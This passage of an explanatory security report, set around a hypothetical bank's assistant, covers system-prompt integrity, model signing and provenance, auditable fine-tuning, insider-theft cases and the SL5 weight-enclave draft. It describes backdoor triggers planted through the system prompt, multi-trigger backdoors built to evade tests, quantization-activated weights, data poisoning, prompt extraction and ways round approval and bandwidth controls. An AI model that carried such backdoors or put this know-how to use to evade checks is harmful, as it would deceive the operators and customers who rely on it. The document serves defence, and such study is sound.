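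An attacker can also use the system prompt to trigger a backdoor already in the weights. Suppose a dishonest supplier has trained the bank's model to give bad advice whenever the phrase "template 7-kestrel" appears in its input. Typing the phrase as a customer would affect only the attacker's own conversation, but an accomplice at the bank could put it in the system prompt, where it would be part of every conversation. A reviewer would probably take the new line for a version label. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a similar scheme, in which a foreign intelligence service has insiders place a secret passphrase in a company's code so that a poisoned coding model will recognise it.

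Ordinary tests usually miss backdoors but have a good chance of catching this one. If the bank reruns its tests with the new prompt, every test will contain the trigger, and the bad advice should show up. The attacker's best response is a backdoor with several triggers, which Banerjee and Aarne also describe. If the backdoor requires both the phrase and a question about pensions, for example, the bank will catch it only if its tests ask about pensions.

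### Does a system prompt need to be secret?

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It advises assuming that users can discover the prompt. The prompt should therefore contain no passwords or keys, and the business shouldn't rely on it as a security control. If the bank's prompt contains a database password, a leak exposes the database. If the prompt is the only thing that stops customers from seeing each other's accounts, the bank has a serious problem even if the prompt never leaks.

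Guo and colleagues tested how well a recent model, GPT-5-Mini, keeps a secret. In one test, the prompt contained the answer to a maths question and the user tried to extract it. The model withheld the answer in 96 to 97% of cases, and in 99% after the extra training. The test counted hints as a success for the model, so some information may still have leaked. On TensorTrust, a set of attacks from an online game about guarding a secret code, the model scored only 76% when the instructions were in the developer message, and 91% after training.

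Even 99% is not enough for secrecy. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, then the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Attempts aren't really independent, and the bank might block a customer who makes 100 of them. But one success is enough, because whoever gets the prompt can publish it. These tests also concern short secrets, such as a password. A rule that shapes the assistant's answers is harder to hide, because a patient customer can work it out from what the assistant refuses to do. A leak needn't involve the model either, since CodeWall's agent read Lilli's prompts straight from the database.

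The bank still has reasons to keep the prompt private. It may have spent months refining the prompt and would rather not give it to a competitor. Secrecy also slows evasion. A fraudster who reads that the assistant refers transfers above £5,000 to a person will ask for £4,900. However, he could also find the limit by trial and error, and the bank should enforce it in code anyway.

The case for publishing system prompts is that outsiders can notice what the company misses or would prefer not to mention. The New York Times tested Grok with dated versions of its prompt, asking each version 41 political questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the changes up to 11 July 2025 had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. Later that month, Willison (2025)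 could see in xAI's public records exactly which lines it had added after the Hitler episode. Hidden prompts don't get this scrutiny until they leak. In October 2026, the news site eSecurity Planet published Ofonagoro's (2026) *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*, whose title describes the kind of instruction a company is unlikely to announce.

The published prompt file may not match the prompt the model receives. In July 2025 the old instructions entered through code, so reading the main prompt file wouldn't have revealed them. Outsiders also need the history of changes. xAI included the system prompt when it released the code of its programming tool Grok Build, but Willison noted that everything came in a single batch with no record of earlier versions.

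Publishing the system prompt seems clearly worthwhile for a chatbot that comments on politics to millions of people. The bank has less to gain from publication and can reasonably keep its prompt private, as long as nothing in it would do serious damage if leaked. Protecting the prompt against changes matters much more than keeping it secret.

### Changing one line of the bank's prompt

Suppose a product manager at the bank wants shorter answers and proposes to add "Keep every answer under 60 words." A careful bank would handle the change like this:

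1. She enters it in a version control system, which records who changed which line, when and why. If something goes wrong, the bank can restore the previous version within minutes.
2. Someone from another team reviews it. The release software refuses any prompt without a recorded approval, whoever is asking. This would have blocked an edit like the one that bypassed xAI's reviewers in May.
3. Automatic tests run on the complete new prompt, with the weights and adapter that the bank actually uses. Reviewers do miss things, as they did at xAI in February. Here the tests might show that the assistant now leaves out an overdraft charge to stay under 60 words.
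4. The release software signs the approved prompt. Only this software can write to the place where the bank stores its prompts. The program that talks to customers can read them but not change them, so a flaw like the one in Lilli's search feature wouldn't let an attacker rewrite anything.
5. The assistant's software checks the signature when it loads the prompt. Just before each request, it also checks that the text in the system position is the approved text and nothing else. Without this second check, faulty code could add old instructions to a correctly signed file, much as xAI's did in July.
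6. The new prompt goes to 1% of customers for a few days before everyone gets it.

Step 5 needs care because prompts often include details that change, such as the date or the customer's name. The bank can sign a template with marked gaps and have the software fill them only from fixed sources. A gap that accepts free text, such as a nickname the customer chose, would let her insert her own text into the system prompt.

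The tests in step 3 also have to be large enough. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of test questions correctly with the old prompt and 87% with the new one. With 200 questions per prompt, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.87 × 0.13/200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points,

so a real drop of three points looks just like chance. With 2,000 questions the standard error is about one point, and the drop stands out. (Asking both versions the same questions and comparing them one by one usually reduces the number needed.) More questions of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have helped Anthropic, though, because it found its problem only when it tried a wider range of tests.

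The bank keeps passwords and keys out of this process, in a separate store that only its ordinary code can read. When a customer asks for her balance, the model calls the balance tool, and the code behind that tool fetches the password, logs in to the database and returns only the balance. The model never sees the password, so a customer can't get the model to reveal it.

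## How can anyone check that the deployed model is the one that was tested?

The bank's test results apply to its live assistant only if the weights, prompt and surrounding code are the ones it tested. The bank can check this by comparing hashes, but a large model is made up of several files. The bank's copy might consist of 30 files of weights, an adapter, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a chat template (which puts markers between the system prompt and the customer's message) and a settings file. Changing any one of them can change the assistant's answers.

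### Signing a whole folder

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard for covering such a collection with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, explains the reasoning behind it. The process has four steps:

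1. The signing program computes a hash of every file. It can hash many files at once, and can split very large ones into pieces.
2. It writes the names and hashes into a list, the manifest, with a fixed layout so that the same files always give the same manifest. Hashing the manifest gives a root hash, a single short string that identifies the whole model.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file. The model's own files don't change.
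4. Before loading the model, the bank's software checks the signature, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the manifest. If one hash differs, the software rejects the model.

A manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings files, which people often leave out of the signature because they expect to edit them. An attacker could add a sentence to the bank's chat template, and a signature that covered only the weights would still pass. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature at runtime blocks the attack.

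A signature check would also pass if an attacker swapped in another model the developer had signed, such as last year's version. The bank should therefore put the root hash of the version it tested into its deployment settings and have the software reject anything else. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes this kind of check, along with signature checks, for KServe, a widely used system for serving models. KServe otherwise accepts whatever bytes the storage service returns.

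These checks needn't be slow. In Kliukovkin's measurements, hashing the files as they downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. But the check happens only once, so anyone who can write to the disk afterwards can still alter the files before the model server reads them. Kliukovkin's design gives the server read-only access, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

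### Stolen keys and dishonest signers

A signature is worth little once somebody has stolen the private key, and a company that keeps one key for years has to protect it for years. Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF recommends, avoids this by using a new key each time. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes roughly this process for models:

1. The person or program that wants to sign logs in through an ordinary identity provider, such as the company's login system.
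2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a fresh key to that identity. The certificate expires after a short time, long enough to sign one model.
3. The signer signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The bank checks that the signature is valid, that it belongs to the identity it expected, and that the log contains it.

A thief now has to hijack the login instead of stealing a key. When a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, the log makes the signature visible, so the company can discover it if somebody is watching the log. Customers may have installed the model by then, so the announcement overstates the protection when it suggests that the log prevents such releases.

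Attackers can sometimes get malicious code signed without stealing the signing key. In the SolarWinds attack, the code got into the product before the company signed it, so the company's own process produced a valid signature, although CoSAI cites the attack as an example of a leaked key. CoSAI warns that an insider could similarly tamper with a model's weights between the end of training and publication, and it recommends signing at both points. A signature at the end of training would expose that change, but not a backdoor that came from the training data. Even a genuine signature shows only where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, not that the model behaves well.

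### Who signs and who checks

According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, although IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has tried signing each model itself during upload, using the uploader's identity.

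An uploader's signature doesn't show who trained the model. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group and works on security at OpenAI, says in OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (2026) that security researchers have uploaded malicious versions of Meta's Llama models to show that a familiar name proves nothing. The bank has to know in advance whose signature to expect. IBM's instructions, for example, give the signer's exact email address.

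Checking has lagged behind signing, so many signatures probably go unchecked. NVIDIA's deployment software compares checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* lists six manual steps for checking the signature. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that enforcement at serving time was still mostly manual. That same month, Maruseac wrote that automatic checks might later be added to frameworks such as PyTorch, the software that loads many models.

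### Compressed copies

Many businesses run a quantized copy of a model, with each weight rounded to perhaps 4 bits, so the developer's signature doesn't match it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who planted a backdoor during the conversion could also produce a valid signature.

One way to check is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the record. The file format has no field for the build environment (the compiler, processor type and so on), which can affect rounding.

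Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files in four repositories from the published descriptions alone. They reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary Intel-type processors after adding only a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe for each part. One compiler setting also gave identical output on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

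They also tried accepting copies that differed slightly from their own. Random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and the statistical test completely missed a targeted edit, so requiring an exact match is worth the extra effort. It is easier for the bank to convert the model itself, then test and sign the result. The bank needs to test the converted file because an attacker can design weights that behave well at full precision but badly after conversion, even if nobody tampers with the conversion.

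### Linking the test result to its ingredients

A provenance record is signed evidence of how a file was made and what went into it. Software companies already use such records. In-toto is a standard format for these statements, each of which attaches a claim to a particular file's hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets rules for what a build record should contain and how well the build system should resist tampering. Google (2023) argued that the existing SLSA rules apply to training as to any other build, though describing datasets and pretrained models as inputs still needed work.

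The bank could keep four records:

| Record | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The developer | Root hash of the base weights |
| Dataset | The bank's data department | Hash of the approved conversations |
| Training | The training system | Hashes of the base weights, dataset and training code that went in, and of the adapter that came out |
| Test | The bank's test team | Hashes of the base weights, adapter, system prompt, serving code and test questions, with the scores |

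The hashes connect the records. The adapter's hash appears as the output of the training record and again in the test record, so an auditor can trace a test score back to the conversations used in training. If somebody finds 200 false conversations in the dataset, the bank can also look up every adapter it trained on them.

When the assistant starts, its software hashes everything it loads and compares the results with the test record. The table shows what happens if somebody swaps only one component.

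| Swap | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered base weights | The hashes don't match the developer's manifest |
| An older, genuine version of the base model | The signature passes, but the root hash isn't the one in the test record |
| An adapter from another of the bank's projects, properly trained and signed | The hash isn't the one in the test record |
| One extra line in the system prompt | The hash isn't the one in the test record |
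| A dataset that somebody edited after approval | The hash in the training record isn't the one that the data department signed, which somebody has to notice |
| False conversations that arrived before the data department signed the dataset | Every check passes |
| Different training data, with the approved dataset's hash written into the training record | Every check passes |

The last swap in the table requires control of the training system, because that system signs the training record. It is also the only one that better verification of training could catch. The false conversations are harder to catch because every record about them is accurate.

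Few models come with a signed record of what they were built from. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared a training dataset, and 29.6% declared a base model. Those declarations are unsigned labels that anyone can type. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is still no efficient way to bind training data to the resulting model. Sharif has drafted a scheme that would chain signed records from the training data to each answer, but it isn't a standard.

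OpenSSF's format currently holds one claim per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of extra files. The working group wants to put all the claims in one file, and considered giving each signed claim its own line. But a bank that wanted to hide a bad test score, for example, could delete that line, and every remaining signature would still be valid. A separately signed list of the claims that should exist would reveal the deletion.

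### Models behind someone else's interface

A business that only sends requests to a model over the internet can't use these checks, because it has no files to hash. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which Gao and colleagues tested nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular company), the distribution of answers differed from that of Meta's published weights. The company might have been running a cheaper compressed copy or just different software, and a customer can't detect the mismatch by reading individual answers.

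Gao and colleagues' test compares answers from the service with answers from the reference weights. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected the distortions they tried with a median power of 77.4%, so it missed a fair number. A customer can run it without the company's help, but only for a model whose weights are public. For a closed model, customers can compare the service only with its own past answers, which reveals a change but not whether the original model was the one that was tested. Stronger checks, including hardware attestation, need the company's cooperation.

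### Why training is harder to check than serving

A model's weights stay the same while it is serving customers, so the bank can compute their hash at any time and expect the same result. Training changes the weights at every step, so nobody knows the correct final hash until training ends, and the obvious way to check it is to repeat the training.

Even an honest second run may give a different hash. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In a common 32-bit format,

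(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it back down. But

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

An AI chip adds many values in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run, which can change how the results are rounded. The differences are usually tiny, but each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so they carry forward. A mismatch between the final hashes of two training runs is therefore not evidence of tampering.

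Developers can try to make training reproducible by fixing the order of the data, the random numbers, the software versions and the hardware, and by using only operations that always add numbers in the same order. A second party can then repeat the run and expect the resulting weights to have the same hash. Repeating the run doubles the computation needed, and some operations have no reproducible version on some chips.

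It is cheaper to save checkpoints and have an auditor repeat only a few stretches between them. Each checkpoint has to include the optimiser state as well as the weights. The popular AdamW method keeps two running averages for every weight, so with 2 bytes for the weight and 4 for each average, a model with 70 billion weights needs

70 × 10⁹ × (2 + 4 + 4) bytes = 700 gigabytes

per checkpoint. Saving one after each of 1,000 steps would take 700 terabytes. Saving every hundredth takes 7 terabytes, but the auditor then has to repeat up to 100 steps to check one. The bank is in a better position because it trains only an adapter. If the adapter has 50 million weights, a checkpoint takes half a gigabyte, and the bank can keep all 1,000.

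Saved checkpoints need protection too. Maruseac mentions cases where interns sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting checkpoints from which the jobs later restarted. If the system had signed each checkpoint when saving it and checked the signature before resuming training, it would have detected the corruption.

### Auditable fine-tuning

Suppose the bank had instead sent its conversations to the provider of a proprietary model for fine-tuning and never received the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system designed for such customers.

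1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model. The customer hashes its dataset, and the two agree on the training settings.
2. AFTUNE divides the run into a grid of blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers of the model over a few steps of training.
3. During training, the provider saves the numbers that cross the edges of the blocks, which include the signals between layers and, at intervals, the weights and optimiser state. It sends the customer their hashes, so it can't change the numbers later without detection.
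4. After training, the customer picks blocks at random.
5. A trusted execution environment on the provider's side loads the saved numbers for each chosen block, checks their hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. It tells the customer only whether they agree, so the weights stay secret.

The provider doesn't know in advance which blocks the customer will pick. If it tampers with *k* blocks and the customer checks a share *π* of them, the chance of catching it is about

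1 − (1 − *π*)*ᵏ*.

Jin and colleagues consider an earlier attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples. If a provider added these to the training run, they would affect at least 22 of the blocks where data enters the model. A customer who checked 10% of those blocks would catch this with probability 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. But if the provider altered the weights within a single block, a customer who checked 10% of all blocks would have only a 10% chance of noticing.

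A cautious customer can check everything. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on 2,048 examples is divided into 128 blocks, each covering four layers and eight steps. Checking each block takes about 48 seconds, so checking them all takes 1.7 hours, compared with about a minute for ordinary training, although many machines can share the work.

AFTUNE slowed training by 18 to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11 to 28% for Qwen3-14B. Storage is a heavier burden, since the provider had to keep 131 to 201 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples with Llama and 179 to 304 gigabytes with Qwen. At the Llama rate, one pass through the bank's 50,000 conversations would produce 3.2 to 4.9 terabytes, for a model whose weights take up 16 gigabytes.

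The comparison in step 5 has to allow for rounding errors, and an attacker might try to make changes small enough to pass as one. This looks difficult during training, because the attacks that Jin and colleagues tried needed changes to the weights that were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. The same system can also check individual answers after deployment, but with the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors were large enough for an attacker to alter an answer undetected. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for checking answers, which many services avoid because it is slower and uses more memory.

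AFTUNE would detect the last swap in the table, where someone trains on different data and records the approved hash. It wouldn't detect false conversations in the customer's own dataset, or a backdoor that was already in the base model when the provider published its hash. The customer also has to trust the hardware that does the checking.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust that hardware. It proves mathematically that a computation was carried out correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then expresses the computation as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy them. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation. Faking a proof for a computation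 that didn't happen is practically impossible, so detection doesn't depend on luck, as it does when the customer samples blocks.

Producing the proof is very slow. Zhou and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system for proving that a model computed its output correctly, handles models with up to 13 billion weights and takes just under 15 minutes per proof. Jin and colleagues describe this as the time needed for a single token. If every token needed its own proof, a 200-token answer would take up to 50 hours.

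Training is even harder to prove, because the proof has to cover the changes to the weights as well as the predictions. Jin and colleagues mention one system, VeriLoRA, that proves fine-tuning, but its overhead restricts it to LoRA adapters. They put the overhead of the leading systems for proving inference (running a finished model) at thousands of times the original computation. One pass through the bank's 50,000 conversations on Llama-3.1-8B takes about 26 minutes at the speed Jin and colleagues measured. AFTUNE would raise that to at most about 35 minutes, plus the time for checking. Even if a proof took only 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning itself, it would take about 18 days.

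The secrecy could still be valuable to a bank, which could prove to a regulator that it trained its adapter on a particular committed dataset without showing anyone its customers' conversations. But the regulator could not inspect those conversations for poisoned data, and fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset also produces a valid proof.

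## How can weights and data be protected from the developer's own staff?

Hashes and signatures show that someone has changed a file, but they don't stop an engineer from copying it, and they offer little protection against an employee who is authorised to sign. An insider is someone who uses authorised access to cause harm, deliberately or not. Two recent US criminal cases involve insiders at AI companies, although neither involves model weights.

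### The OpenAI and Google cases

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They say that cameras showed him near the room on several dates and that he had no authority to enter it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports further allegations that, on 5 October, he entered the room and seemed to look behind the television, and that security staff found a similar recorder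 in a bag with his wallet and ID.

No court has tested these allegations. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). In late November a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* from 3 December reports that prosecutors want him back in custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

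*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. If the allegations are true, OpenAI already had the right rule, since Alfozan wasn't allowed in the room, but it lacked a door that enforced the rule. The company did find the recorder quickly, within about two days.

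The other case lasted much longer. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that made its AI chips run more efficiently. In May 2022, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, he began to take confidential files. According to the indictment, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*, he copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. In about a year, he uploaded more than 1,000 files describing the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. According to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

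A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the theft convictions. Ding was appealing in October.

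Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went on for about a year, which should worry other companies. Google evidently lacked a control that blocked or promptly flagged uploads from a work laptop to a personal account. A thousand files over 250 working days averages four a day, so an alarm for sudden large transfers might well have missed them. The personal account was on Google's own cloud service, which probably made the uploads look more ordinary.

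### Weight enclaves in the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much stricter approach. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels defined by RAND. The document is a first draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, by a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. Its measures are meant to defend against an attacker roughly equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can recruit employees or get its own people hired, so the measures are meant not to depend on any one person's honesty. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

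The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to any outside network, including the internet, though it can link several buildings over encrypted lines. Researchers do most of their work there and can quickly test new code in confined environments. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold the weights of the models that need SL5 protection. Any system that directly accesses those weights has to be in an enclave, whether it trains the model, runs it, fine-tunes it or examines its internal signals. Each enclave is in a single building and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

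An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding tools there, meaning ones that let a researcher type a command and see the result at once. With such tools, a researcher could copy weights already in memory by running a single unreviewed line of code.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a model's internal signals become stronger when it reads about fraud. In an ordinary laboratory she would load the weights into an interactive notebook and try 20 variations in an afternoon. With an enclave, she would do this:

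1. She writes the program in the outer network and tries it on a smaller model that doesn't need SL5 protection.
2. Other staff test and review the program, and the developer signs it.
3. The program runs in the enclave on the protected weights.
4. A short summary comes out, perhaps a few numbers per prompt.

A staff member can get her answer from a signed program without being able to copy the weights. But a signature shows only that a program passed review. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations to get data out. For example, one harmless program might save intermediate results to a file, and another might export files from the same folder. They note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

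The draft is mainly for a developer that uses its best models for its own research, and the public can't reach any part of the network it describes. It therefore doesn't protect a copy licensed to a bank, because that copy runs on the bank's rented machines under whatever controls the bank and its cloud operator have.

### Two people for every sensitive step

Under the draft, two authorised people have to approve sensitive operations on protected weights or on the keys that encrypt them, and at least one of the two has to be a designated weight custodian. A developer could enforce this with an approval button, but anyone who administered the approval software could get around it. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest splitting the key itself. In a simple version, the developer takes the key *K*, generates a random string *R* of the same length, and gives one custodian *R* and the other

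*K ⊕ R*,

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of *K* wherever *R* has a 1. Flipping the same bits again restores the key:

(*K ⊕ R*) *⊕ R = K*.

Either share alone is indistinguishable from random noise, so one dishonest custodian can't decrypt anything.

The draft also requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms that hold the equipment, and a continuous escort for everyone else. These rooms, called Red Zones, are shielded and built to a version of the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. Interlocking doors stop anyone from following a colleague in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones aren't allowed.

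An unauthorized person would find it very hard to hide a recorder in a Red Zone room. An ordinary executive conference room isn't in a Red Zone, so the developer would have to move its most confidential conversations into one to get this protection.

The draft also assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the job gives to protected models and critical infrastructure. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances.

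| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Much the same | Much the same |
| SenL-3 | More thorough | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with referees | Also gives notice of travel and accepts the two-person rules |
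| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems; new screening every 13 months | Also follows special custodian procedures and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The SenL-3 obligations closely fit the Ding case. While at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, and he kept this secret. A duty to report foreign contacts does little to stop an employee who is prepared to lie, so it mainly helps a company that checks what its employees report.

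Two-person approval can also fail because honest approvers don't read the requests. Suppose 1% of staff are dishonest and the system picks the second approver at random. A dishonest employee then has only a 1% chance of getting a dishonest partner, but if honest approvers approve 90% of requests without reading them, the request will still succeed about 90% of the time. NIST's guidance recommends rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Rotation doesn't make anyone read more carefully, so keeping the number of requests small enough for people to look at each one probably matters more.

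Anthropic published a less restrictive set of protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, employees' computers could run only approved software, and the company had begun to limit the outbound bandwidth of the systems that held the weights. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at criminals and other attackers without a state's resources. They were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, by which Anthropic meant people who already had access to systems that process the weights or could request it. The SL5 draft is most concerned with these insiders. Anthropic serves its models to the public, so it could not have disconnected them from the internet as the draft requires.

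### Limiting how fast data can leave

Both Anthropic and the SL5 task force use bandwidth limits because weights are so large. If a file has *S* bytes and the connection carries *B* bits a second, copying the file takes at least

8*S/B* seconds.

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure for the limit, which they say should depend on the size of the model and the threat. Suppose it is 1 megabit a second. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so copying it takes

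8 × (2 × 10¹²) / 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 185 days. A thief could first compress each weight to four bits, which cuts the file to half a terabyte and the time to about 46 days. Both figures assume that the thief has the whole connection. If legitimate traffic takes up 90% of it, the compressed copy needs about 463 days.

The draft calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so a thief who controlled every computer in the enclave would still have to wait. In that time somebody may notice the traffic, and even if every alarm fails, the model loses value as newer ones appear.

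The bandwidth limit works only if the model's legitimate outputs are much smaller than its weights, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state openly. This is plausible for internal research. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries around 31,000 tokens a second, enough for thousands of people to read at once. If AI agents need more bandwidth, the draft suggests processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what is necessary, for example by removing the model's written reasoning.

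The assumption fails for a popular chatbot. A million simultaneous users who each receive 20 tokens a second need 640 megabits a second, which is enough to transfer 2 terabytes in about seven hours. The developer could divide the traffic among 100 sites, each limited to 6.4 megabits a second. Stealing the weights from one site would then take 29 days, but a thief with access to all 100 could take a different piece from each and finish in about seven hours.

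The limit also does very little for anything small. The table gives rough times at 1 megabit a second.

| What leaves | Assumed size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| The same weights at four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 46 days |
| The bank's adapter | 100 megabytes | 13 minutes |
| 50,000 fine-tuning conversations | 100 megabytes | 13 minutes |
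| 2,000 pages of plain text, about as much as Ding took | 6 megabytes | 48 seconds |
| A system prompt | 10 kilobytes | Less than a tenth of a second |

Limiting the rate of outgoing data would not protect the fine-tuning data, the system prompt or research secrets, so these need their own access controls. The limit also would not stop an insider from distilling the model, since at 1 megabit a second they could still send out about 2.7 billion tokens of its answers in a day.

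A thief can also avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a drive, since 2 terabytes fit on one the size of a coin. The draft requires encrypted physical media when a transfer between enclaves is too big for the bandwidth limit, so drives full of weights will sometimes leave the building legitimately. The doors, escorts and split keys therefore matter as much as the limit.

None of this prevents tampering, because the attacker only has to send data in and the bandwidth limit applies only to outbound data. Even if the limit applied both ways, the targeted edit *W′ = W + uvᵀ* from earlier needs only two lists of 4,096 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, which would get through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about an eighth of a second. The enclave relies on signed code and two-person approval to prevent tampering. These would make it hard to run an unauthorised program that edits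 the weights, but an approved fine-tuning program will learn from poisoned data as readily as from good data. Under the draft, outside data stays in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review some or all of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### Executives, administrators and data editors

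An executive can get around a control that requires two keys by ordering both custodians to use theirs. The project leaders whom Forethought worries about could likewise use their ordinary authority to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Sensitivity levels don't help much against the people who run the company, because those people also decide who gets which level.

The draft doesn't solve this problem. It lets the developer's own chief security officer or a site security manager certify that a facility meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification means much compared with a government inspection. A chief security officer whom the chief executive can dismiss isn't in a strong position to refuse certification.

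Splitting the key helps somewhat, because an executive without a share has to involve at least two other people, who can object or later testify. A developer could also give one share to someone outside the chain of command, such as an auditor who answers to the board. That person would have to be available at short notice and know enough to tell a routine operation from a suspicious one.

Administrators are harder to spot because they never need to ask for the weights. They manage the list of approvers, the signing service, the door badges and the logs. An administrator who can create accounts can create a second one for herself and approve her own requests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends the highest level of protection for the management plane, the separate network through which administrators control servers remotely, and recommends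 treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

The usual remedy is to divide the work so that the person who writes code for the enclave doesn't sign it, and the person who runs the logs can't open the enclave. The draft also calls for tamper-evident logs and for chips that block administrators from reading protected memory. These mechanisms and the people who run them become part of the trusted computing base, because the safety of the weights depends on who can approve access to them. The developer can keep the group of trusted people small and monitor it closely, but can't eliminate it.

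Staff who edit fine-tuning data are a different problem, since changing the data is their job. Suppose a team changes 5,000 records a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Checking everything would take about 42 hours of work every day, so a real reviewer will sample. If she reads a random 2% of the changes, she spends 50 minutes a day. When an insider submits 250 poisoned records, the chance that she reads at least one is

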